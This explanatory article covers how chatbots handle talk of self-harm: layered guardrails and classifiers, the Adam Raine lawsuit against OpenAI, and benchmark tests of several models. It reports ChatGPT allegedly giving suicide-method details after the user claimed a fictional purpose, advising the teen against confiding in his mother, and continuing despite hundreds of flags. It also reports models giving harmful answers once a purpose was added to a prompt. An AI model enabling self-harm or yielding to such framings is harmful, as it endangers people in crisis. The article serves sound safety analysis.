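# Why guardrails on chatbots cannot cover every conversation: the case of self-harm redirection

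## How chatbots are made to respond to talk of self-harm

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States, contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a helpline elsewhere at findahelpline.com.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose programs that answer in ordinary language, and some users write to them about wanting to die or hurt themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every hundred million users. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure.

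Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that search engines have answered queries about self-harm with a crisis number for more than a decade. But a search engine handles one query at a time, while a chatbot carries on a conversation, sometimes a very long one, and people return to it before, during and after a crisis.

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a chatbot's replies within set limits. When a person talks about self-harm, companies usually want the chatbot to give a redirect, a reply that withholds the harmful content and points the person towards help, such as a crisis line. Most of the measures used to produce a redirect are text-level safeguards, which detect and act on only the words of the conversation. These include written instructions, safety training, and filtering programs known as classifiers.

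### From message to reply

A chatbot's provider can place written instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's first message, and a company that builds its own product on the model can add more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source so that a lower one cannot override a higher one. Root rules, which no message can override, come first and include prohibitions on conduct that could cause direct physical harm to people. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally defaults that context alone can change.

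Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, a model in a conversation about mental health should acknowledge the person's feelings, avoid judgement and diagnosis, offer crisis resources where appropriate, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. One of the sample replies marked as a violation is essentially a disclaimer and a hotline number. This rule has only user-level authority, so a user or developer can change it with an explicit instruction, but they cannot change the root rules this way.

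OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behaviour the company wants from its models, but it does not run like program code on each incoming message. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match it.

Safety training brings a model closer to the rules by making it more likely to refuse or redirect in set situations. Broadly, people write or rate replies to sample conversations, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the good ones. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its August account of the safeguards in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, released that same month, OpenAI also began training for partial answers, which stay general where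 detail could be dangerous, so the model can do something between answering in full and refusing.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work that OpenAI reported in October 2025, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating replies from different models. Agreement between raters ranged from 71% to 77%, so the standard for a good reply is itself somewhat imprecise. Training also gives a model tendencies rather than a rule that an engineer could look up and check. These tendencies are strong in situations that resemble the training examples and harder to be sure of elsewhere.

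A classifier is a separate program that labels messages or replies as risky or not. In OpenAI's August 2025 account, classifiers check the chatbot's replies and the system blocks any they identify as going against the safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs a classifier over active conversations. When it flags possible suicidal thinking or a fictional scenario centred on suicide or self-harm, a banner pointing to human support appears on the screen.

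Developers have to decide how sure a classifier must be before it acts. If the threshold is too high, the safeguard will miss conversations with real risk. OpenAI acknowledged that content had got through in this way, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds. If the threshold is too low, there will be a great many false alarms, because real risk is rare.

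OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If a classifier caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else (both rates are invented for illustration), then in a million messages it would flag 495 of the 500 that carry signs of risk, along with 9,995 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 21 would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

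A classifier can also detect risk only when it shows in the words being scored. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by a company that employs several of the researchers. One Ash user had explained a private code for self-harm and for degrees of danger. When later messages used only the code, the classifier did not trigger because nothing in them mentioned self-harm outright. A model that still has the user's explanation in the conversation may be able to work out what the code means, which is one argument for having both layers.

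Safeguards are layered because one may catch what another misses. If two layers each missed one case in 20, and their misses were independent, only one case in 400 would get past both. Text-level safeguards probably do worse than that because they work from the same words, so a message oblique enough to get past one is more likely than average to get past the next.

When the layers work, the chatbot redirects the person to crisis support. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the US, to Samaritans in the UK and to findahelpline.com elsewhere. Companies disagree about what else the reply should do. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies as of February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini redirected high-probability self-harm prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT also offered grounding exercises (simple techniques for steadying someone in acute distress).

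They doubt that the first approach meets clinical standards. A clinician would try to connect the patient directly with the next source of care and would draw up a safety plan with them, whereas telling someone to call 988 does neither. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Even a redirect that works as intended can leave someone in crisis to seek care on their own, when they are least able to do so.

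### Changes since August 2025

OpenAI has since changed most of these layers. In October 2025 it announced a retrained default model, and it had begun to route sensitive conversations that started on other models to safer ones. OpenAI tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated grading rated the model compliant with the company's own definition of a good reply 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

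In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate rules for users aged 13 to 17. It also described the early rollout of a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the teenage version, and adults can verify their age.

The larger change came in May 2026, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT more context to work from. In its original account, OpenAI had said it still needed to address cases where a person speaks of suicide in one chat and later opens another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for this situation. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, the system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI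 also trained ChatGPT to consider earlier messages when interpreting a request, because a question that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after a user has expressed despair for an hour.

OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) announces, in Japanese, a "trusted contact" feature for ChatGPT. Adults can name someone whom the company may alert after automated detection and a check by trained reviewers. The company's August 2025 account had described human review only for threats against other people.

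OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave safer replies than the preceding model in the company's own tests. The improvement was in severe cases where the danger emerges from context and not from an explicit request. The finding covers high-risk scenarios in general, with no separate result for self-harm.

### What the words leave out

All the text-level layers share a limit that better engineering can only partly reduce. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Written instructions are fixed before the person types anything, safety training shapes the response to whatever they type, and a classifier scores the text. None of the three has access to the person's circumstances beyond that text.

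According to the *Model Spec*, when an outside company builds a product on one of OpenAI's models, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. In ChatGPT itself, the user's age may be a prediction. The model may also be missing part of the conversation, because when a chat exceeds the amount of text the model can process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts are gone.

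The person's state is even harder to judge. Explicit statements are the easiest to recognise, but Saltz and Leibowicz also describe implicit signs, such as a feeling of being a burden or of not belonging, that a person can express without mentioning death. Past behaviour, particularly earlier suicide attempts and self-harm, predicts suicide better than any of these signs, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A person's risk can also rise and fall within one conversation.

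Measuring chatbots against perfect knowledge would be unfair, since clinicians do not have it either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Nobody can say with certainty which ones. But a clinician may know the patient's history, works under a legal duty of care and can call in other people, while a text-level safeguard has only the transcript.

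A user's stated reason for a request is also hard to judge. A novelist may want a realistic scene, and a nursing student may have an essay due, but a person in danger can give either reason, and the system cannot check it. Refusing everyone would fail the novelist and the student, but the system can't accept every explanation without failing the person in danger. The safety summaries help a little, since an earlier disclosure can cast doubt on a later explanation, but they don't let the model verify what the user says.

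### How many conversations there are

Testing cannot cover every conversation a user might have with a chatbot, though this alone does not show that guardrails must fail. If a user could send any of ten meaningfully different messages at each turn, there would be 10^20 possible conversations after twenty turns. A test set of 10,000 conversations, ten times the roughly 1,000 that OpenAI reported using for self-harm in October 2025, would cover one in 10^16 of them. Testing them all at a billion conversations a second would take more than 3,000 years.

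This argument proves very little. The total depends heavily on the guess of ten meaningfully different messages per turn. With two, there are only about a million conversations, and the same test set covers nearly 1% of them. More importantly, models generalise from examples, so nobody needs to list every case. The same calculation applies to conversations about cooking, yet chatbots cope well with combinations of ingredients that no tester tried. A model that has learned to recognise despair in thousands of conversations may recognise it in wordings that none of them contained.

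Testers can estimate how often a chatbot fails without trying every possible conversation. Opinion pollsters learn about a country of millions from about a thousand people, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it includes. If testers drew 10,000 conversations at random from real use and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That would be strong evidence that failures are rare, but a rate just under that bound would still mean almost 300 failures in every million such conversations.

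Most test sets are not random samples, because researchers write the prompts or select them for difficulty. Stamatis and colleagues argue that small sets of this kind can miss the indirect and idiosyncratic ways real users express distress. A model can pass such a test after learning something narrower than its trainers intended. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. The company has already admitted one example of this pattern, which is that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows long.

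The number of possible conversations matters less than whether the chatbot's failures cluster, and around what. When a conversation contains warning signs that the model misses, more varied training and better tests should help, and OpenAI's reported gains suggest that they do. It is much less clear how training could help when someone at risk and someone not at risk type the same words.

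## The case of Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and by late autumn he was also writing to it about his anxiety and about feeling nothing. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death.

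On 26 August 2025, Adam Raine's parents filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

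Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the family's side. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. It quotes messages that the lawyers selected. OpenAI says the excerpts need more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's version against the full record.

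### What the family alleges

The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave their son crisis resources but went on discussing suicide when he pressed. On one occasion, when he wrote repeatedly that he was about to end his life, it answered each message with a gentle suggestion to reach out for help and carried on talking. They say it often gave no warning at all. Redirection is meant to send people to others who can help, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT once advised their son against confiding in his mother.

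According to the law firm Edelson PC, Adam asked ChatGPT about suicide methods in March 2025, and it answered. It offered further help if he was asking as a writer, and said it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked for something more specific, ChatGPT at first did not answer and gave him crisis resources, but it answered after he said the question was for fiction. The firm argues that the chatbot itself had taught him how to get past its safeguard.

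If the family's account is right, ChatGPT didn't need to verify that Adam was writing fiction, because he had told it at length about his suicidal thoughts less than two weeks earlier. A novelist is unlikely to have had that conversation first. So this case was easier than the hardest ones, in which nothing in the text distinguishes a writer from a person in danger.

It is less clear how much of that history ChatGPT used when it answered. The lawyers write in one place that it had the full history of Adam's suicidal thoughts, and in another that OpenAI had programmed it to ignore the accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent each time. Both could be true, since a system can store information without using it. The Raines also allege that in the weeks before he died, Adam told ChatGPT about several attempts, a history that most AI systems never receive. ChatGPT responded with sympathy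 and, at times, advice to get medical attention, and the conversation continued.

The complaint also contains figures from OpenAI's moderation system, a classifier that gives each message and image a probability of containing self-harm content. Edelson PC counts 377 flagged messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. Its memory feature had recorded that he was 16. The lawyers say OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

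The flags are better evidence than the six-to-one ratio of mentions. A referral to a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the total behind that ratio includes redirects. Still, just over half of the flags scored 50% or lower, which suggests a low threshold, and any one of those could easily have been a false alarm.

Hundreds of flags on one account are harder to dismiss as false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, as in the earlier illustration, a user at no risk would have to send about 37,700 messages to collect 377 flags. This is only a rough guide, because false alarms cluster (a novelist writing a book about suicide would set off many). Still, someone should have reviewed the account, because its user was recorded as 16 and its flags rose roughly tenfold in four months and included 23 very high scores.

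The classifier also missed the last image Adam uploaded, shortly before his death. It scored the image 0% for self-harm risk, although the family says the danger was plain to anyone who knew the months of conversation behind it. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for patterns of this kind. They describe what such an analysis would have revealed, but don't allege that OpenAI ever ran one on Adam's account.

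The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have intervened, since ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books. The comparison is fair evidence that it could have, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT should have refused. A novel's title is easy to recognise and a refusal does the reader little harm, while refusing someone in distress might do a lot. OpenAI may also have had no human reviewers for conversations flagged for self-harm, since the human review it described in August 2025 covered only threats against other people.

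### The change in the written rules

The amended complaint accuses OpenAI of loosening its written rules on suicide twice in the year before Adam's death. The first change came on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the model he used. The second came on 12 February 2025, two months before he died. Edelson PC quotes all three versions:

| Version | Subject | What ChatGPT should do |
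|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines, July 2022 | "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | Refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Topics related to mental health | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources when applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation"; not encourage or enable self-harm |
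| Model Spec, February 2025 | Topics related to mental health, and "risky situations" | Acknowledge feelings, gently encourage support or give crisis resources when appropriate, and "never change or quit the conversation"; "try to prevent imminent real-world harm"; never "encourage or enable self-harm" |

The February version also had a list of disallowed content, which included information hazards and sexual content involving minors, but not self-harm. The lawyers take the omission to mean that OpenAI no longer treated self-harm as categorically prohibited.

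They read the 2022 guidelines as an absolute ban on discussing suicide, but the words they quote cover only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for that. The guidelines also seem to be written for the people who wrote sample replies for training, since they include the instruction to "still take on a task" when a question is inappropriate. They are therefore a good record of what OpenAI wanted in 2022, but not of what ChatGPT did.

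The old rule was not better in every respect, because its sample refusal contains no crisis line and no encouragement to talk to anyone. Of the three passages, only the later two mention crisis resources. The family cites an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians asked OpenAI to have ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and referring the person to someone they trust or to 988. That would redirect the person at the first sign of risk, which "I can't answer that" does not do. If a hotline number alone falls short of clinical standards, as Saltz and Leibowicz suspect, a reply without one falls further short.

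The family's argument about the combination of rules is stronger. From May 2024 ChatGPT had to stay in the conversation without enabling self-harm, and each reply was another chance to get this wrong. The lawyers add that the Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. A rule that ends the exchange is crude, but it is much easier to check than one that calls for sympathetic engagement up to some unmarked point.

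OpenAI kept its ban on enabling self-harm, though. Edelson PC acknowledges that the ban was still in the February 2025 Spec and argues that OpenAI knew it was ineffective. If ChatGPT gave Adam the detailed information the family describes, its answers violated the rule then in force and would also have violated the one OpenAI had dropped. The looser wording may have made such answers more likely by changing what OpenAI trained the model to do, but the wording alone can't establish that.

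The timing doesn't establish it either. The lawyers say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. A deepening crisis could produce the same rise under any set of rules. The family also says that ChatGPT first gave detailed answers about methods in January, so the February revision cannot explain how those answers began, though the change of May 2024 might. And because the Spec takes effect only through training, the model's behaviour may not have changed on 12 February, the day the new version was published.

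OpenAI kept the disputed instruction in the October 2025 Spec. To the Raines, this shows that the company has not corrected its central mistake. But the instruction also has a reason unrelated to engagement. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take an abrupt end to the conversation as a rejection.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.

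The news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* puts the period of those redirects at roughly nine months. Raine's family says he started using ChatGPT in September 2024, which would make it about seven. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT redirected him every two or three days on average.

OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and forbid users to bypass its protective measures. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) quotes the company attributing the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks the family's claims. That law protects online services from most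 liability for content that other people supply. How well it applies to a chatbot is debatable, because OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

The same day, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to start with the facts and to make its case respectfully. In a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2025), Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

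If the figure of 100 redirects is right, ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help often and over a long period, and a reader who has seen only the family's extracts could get a misleading picture. The figure also matters for causation, because a jury may ask what one more redirect would have changed.

But the count also hurts OpenAI's case. ChatGPT gives crisis resources when something in the conversation suggests risk, so more than 100 redirects mean that the system detected signs of risk more than 100 times. OpenAI's count and the family's extracts can both be accurate, because the count doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote after each redirect. A reply can open with a helpline and then answer the question, and a firm redirect one day does not undo a harmful answer the next.

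The terms of use may help OpenAI in court, but they do very little to protect users because they work only if the user obeys them. A 16-year-old in crisis is among the people least likely to think of them. If ChatGPT's memory had recorded Raine's age, as the family alleges, OpenAI's system had evidence that a minor was using the account and continued to serve him.

The two sides disagree most sharply about Adam's claim that he wanted the information for fiction. OpenAI treats the claim as a way to get around the safeguards, which its terms forbid. The family says the chatbot raised that possibility first and Adam took it up. OpenAI can reply that he still gave a false reason after ChatGPT had declined to answer. That may be a good legal argument about the terms, but the safeguard still accepted a reason that Adam's earlier messages contradicted.

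Whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death is a separate question from whether its safeguards failed. A jury could decide that the safeguards failed badly but still find OpenAI not liable, because of Adam's earlier history or because it thinks he would have died anyway. It is harder to imagine a jury holding OpenAI liable on the design claims after finding that the safeguards had not failed.

### Which failures were gaps in coverage

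The Raines allege three kinds of safeguard failure. In the first, the makers did not foresee a situation. In the second, they foresaw it but relaxed the rule for it. In the third, the system detected the danger, but the makers had not arranged any response. Only the first is a gap in coverage, so only the first would support the idea that guardrails cannot cover every conversation.

The final image is the clearest example of such a gap. A classifier gave it a score of zero when, on the family's account, it should have scored very high. ChatGPT's acceptance of a fictional purpose is probably another example. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help writers and to protect people in distress, but the model seems to have had no reliable way to respond to someone who appeared to be both. The ban on enabling self-harm covered that exchange, but training had not taught ChatGPT to apply it there. OpenAI admitted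 a similar problem with long conversations on the day the Raines sued. The lawyers call that explanation a distraction because, they say, ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

The rule changes, by contrast, were a choice OpenAI made, unrelated to the astronomical number of possible conversations. The company had anticipated that users would bring up self-harm, since its 2022 guidelines list it by name, and it later decided to handle the subject differently. People can reasonably disagree about whether that was wise, but if it was a mistake, OpenAI could correct it by changing the rules again and training the model to follow them.

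The flags are even less of a coverage problem. If the family's figures are right, the classifier correctly flagged messages hundreds of times, and a more sensitive one would mostly have produced more warnings that nobody acted on. OpenAI needed to decide what to do when, say, a teenager's account gets a tenth high score within a month. It could have had a person read the conversation, locked the topic, or contacted a parent. Each option has drawbacks. Reviewers would read private messages that turn out to be harmless, and some users would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew. Those are good reasons to design the response carefully, but they don't mean OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the conversation.

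The Raine case is therefore weaker evidence for the limits of text-level safeguards than it first appears. The family alleges that some of what went wrong was a failure to interpret text, but their gravest allegation is that OpenAI had already interpreted it correctly and did nothing. This distinction could also matter in court. Negligence depends partly on what a defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and it is harder for a company to plead "unforeseeable use" if its own software was flagging that use 20 times a week.

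### Where the suits stand

Before the Raines sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project had brought a wrongful-death suit for another family in October 2024, against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. They accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o without enough attention to safety. Some concern suicides, and others concern delusions or psychological harm to users who survived.

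The plaintiffs in those suits asked the courts to handle the cases together, arguing that they involved the same product and many of the same questions. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the request and brought twelve cases, including *Raine*, into a single proceeding in San Francisco. It also stayed all of them until a trial judge was assigned, so the Raines, who had filed months before the others, had to wait. Soon afterwards OpenAI reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more cases.

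More suits against OpenAI followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one that a mother filed in June 2026, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. A federal suit running alongside the Californian ones alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State attorneys general have also begun to sue OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight filed suits in a single week in October.

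KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports the case of a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. His case may be better evidence about current safeguards than *Raine*, because by then OpenAI had retrained its default model and begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models, though it had not yet introduced safety summaries or trusted contacts. If the allegations are true, the changes of October 2025 were not enough to protect him.

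By 1 December 2026, the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and so not subject to strict product liability. If the court agrees, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, and what OpenAI knew from its own flags would matter much more.

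## Repeated safety tests and an audit of 20,000 real conversations

A lawsuit concerns one user, but researchers can send the same messages to many chatbots and count the bad replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and scoring rules, so anyone can rerun it on newer models. Stamatis and colleagues reran four published benchmarks this way in 2026. They also checked how often the safeguards of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, had failed in 20,000 conversations with real people.

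### Two tests from 2025

The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025) describes work by Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University. They found that some of six chatbots stopped redirecting the user after the stated purpose of the conversation changed, even though the user had never withdrawn the intention stated at the start. They also asked what should be able to switch off a protective response.

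A new stated purpose seems like a poor reason to lift the redirect, since someone who still wants the harmful answer has an incentive to offer one. The Raines allege the same order of events, with the disclosure first and the claim about fiction afterwards. But a permanent redirect would also cause problems, because a student who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the spring may be writing a psychology essay in the autumn. Within a single conversation the answer seems easier, because only the person's stated reason for asking has changed.

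That August, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT called *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). CCDH used three accounts posing as 13-year-olds, each with 20 prompts on one subject: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or substance use. It then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model directly, and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. That figure covers all three subjects, so it is not a failure rate for self-harm alone.

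The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. It reported, in a story that PBS carried, that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave the harmful answer. A test that checked only for a warning would have passed many of those replies.

CCDH tested again in October and announced that GPT-5 was more dangerous than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies out of 120 and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the group blamed OpenAI's move from outright refusals to partial answers. That explanation may be right, but the test is weak evidence that GPT-5 is worse. If the two models were equally prone to harmful replies, chance alone would produce a gap at least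 this wide about 15% of the time.

### The same prompts on newer models

Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash alongside models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, on four benchmarks. One consists of openly dangerous requests, and every model handled at least 99.95% of those safely. Another is a set of 30 questions about suicide. The other two are the Northeastern conversations and a set of CCDH prompts, and the models' results differed greatly between them.

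Five models passed the Northeastern test almost every time. The researchers ran its two scripted conversations 100 times each on Ash, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. A language model marked a reply unsafe if it contained enough information to answer the original harmful request. No model scored below 98.9% on either script.

The scoring makes the models look a little safer than they are, because it counts replies rather than conversations. One script has 11 user messages, so a model that answered the first ten safely and the last unsafely would still score 91%. GPT-5.2's 98.9% represents 12 unsafe replies in 100 conversations. Those replies could all come from two conversations or from 12 different ones, and 12 unsafe conversations in 100 would be a much worse result.

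GPT-4o also scored above 99% on both scripts, even though Stamatis and colleagues chose this older model to stand in for the ChatGPT of the original study. Newer models therefore can't fully explain the high scores. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o since the original study. The model may also behave differently through the API, which Stamatis and colleagues used, than in the ChatGPT app, which Schoene and Canca used.

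The CCDH set includes ten prompts on suicide and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues sent each of them 100 times, then tried again with a short added phrase that gave an ordinary purpose for the request. These are the shares of replies that the automated judge marked harmful:

| Model | No purpose given | Purpose added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% |
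| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10% |

GPT-5.1 gave safe replies more than 99% of the time on the Northeastern scripts, but 44% of its replies to the CCDH prompts with no added purpose were harmful. Part of the gap comes from how the tests defined failure. The CCDH judge counted a reply as harmful if it gave any information that could enable self-harm or made self-harm seem normal, while a reply to the Northeastern scripts failed only if it properly answered the request. Even so, the Northeastern score alone would not have led anyone to expect 44%.

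Adding a purpose to the prompts raised the rate of harmful replies for most of the models, but by very different amounts. Kimi K2's rate more than quadrupled, GPT-5's barely changed, and GPT-5.2's fell. Ash's rate rose from almost zero to one in ten, which was not significantly different from Gemini 3 Flash's. The paper's main comparison, in which Ash does better than every general-purpose model, uses the prompts without the added purpose.

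The smaller changes in the table may mean very little, because the thousand replies come from only ten prompts. Switching from always safe to always harmful on one prompt would change a model's result by ten points, so a single prompt could account for GPT-5.1's rise or GPT-5.2's fall. But at least five of the ten prompts must have contributed to Kimi K2's 45-point jump.

OpenAI's models also did not improve steadily from one version to the next. For prompts without a stated purpose, the share of harmful responses rose from 12% for GPT-5 to 44% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 29% for GPT-5.2. A company that tested GPT-5 thoroughly and assumed GPT-5.1 would be at least as safe would have been wrong on these prompts.

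### Passing a test that everyone has seen

A high score on published prompts may mean only that a model has learned how to respond to those prompts and similar ones. This can happen without cheating, because the Northeastern study drew press coverage and a company that reads about a failure in its product will naturally try to fix it.

The fix is worth having because other users may write something similar. But once developers have fixed the chatbot to pass the test, a pass is poor evidence that it has no undiscovered failures.

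Testers have to vary the prompts to find out how far a safety improvement extends. When Stamatis and colleagues changed one phrase to add a purpose for the request, Kimi K2's safeguards largely failed. They also tested the CCDH prompts on other subjects. The same added purpose hardly affected GPT-5's replies on suicide and self-harm, but this resistance did not carry over to eating disorders, where its harmful replies nearly doubled, from 18% to 34%.

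Schoene and Canca found a similar split when they tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that most of the models now withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. This is good evidence of progress and suggests that the repairs went beyond the two original scripts. The safeguards were easy to get around on most of the other conditions. Claude did best overall, while the most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81% on sensitive mental health questions. Failures were more likely when the researchers hid the user's intent.

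Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had already found this pattern in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but the nonprofit still judged them unsafe for the full range of conditions that affect young people.

Companies have an obvious reason to start with guardrails for suicide, because a failure there can be fatal. Schoene argues that they could build the same guardrails for eating disorders or substance use, and asks why they haven't. These gaps also matter for suicide prevention, because a person at risk may write only about depression or an eating disorder.

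Even the tests on suicide mostly use people who state their meaning plainly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers tests by Mpathic, a Seattle company, in which clinicians led the benchmark design. Six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

### Reading what people really wrote

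Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 randomly selected conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data for research. Half of the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December.

Ash has two safeguards that work separately. Its conversational model is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources in its replies. A classifier reads the user's messages but not the model's replies. A fast program first flags anything possibly relevant, then a slower one removes the false alarms. If a message is still flagged after both steps, a banner with crisis resources appears. The audit counted a conversation with real risk as missed only if the user got crisis resources from neither the banner nor the model.

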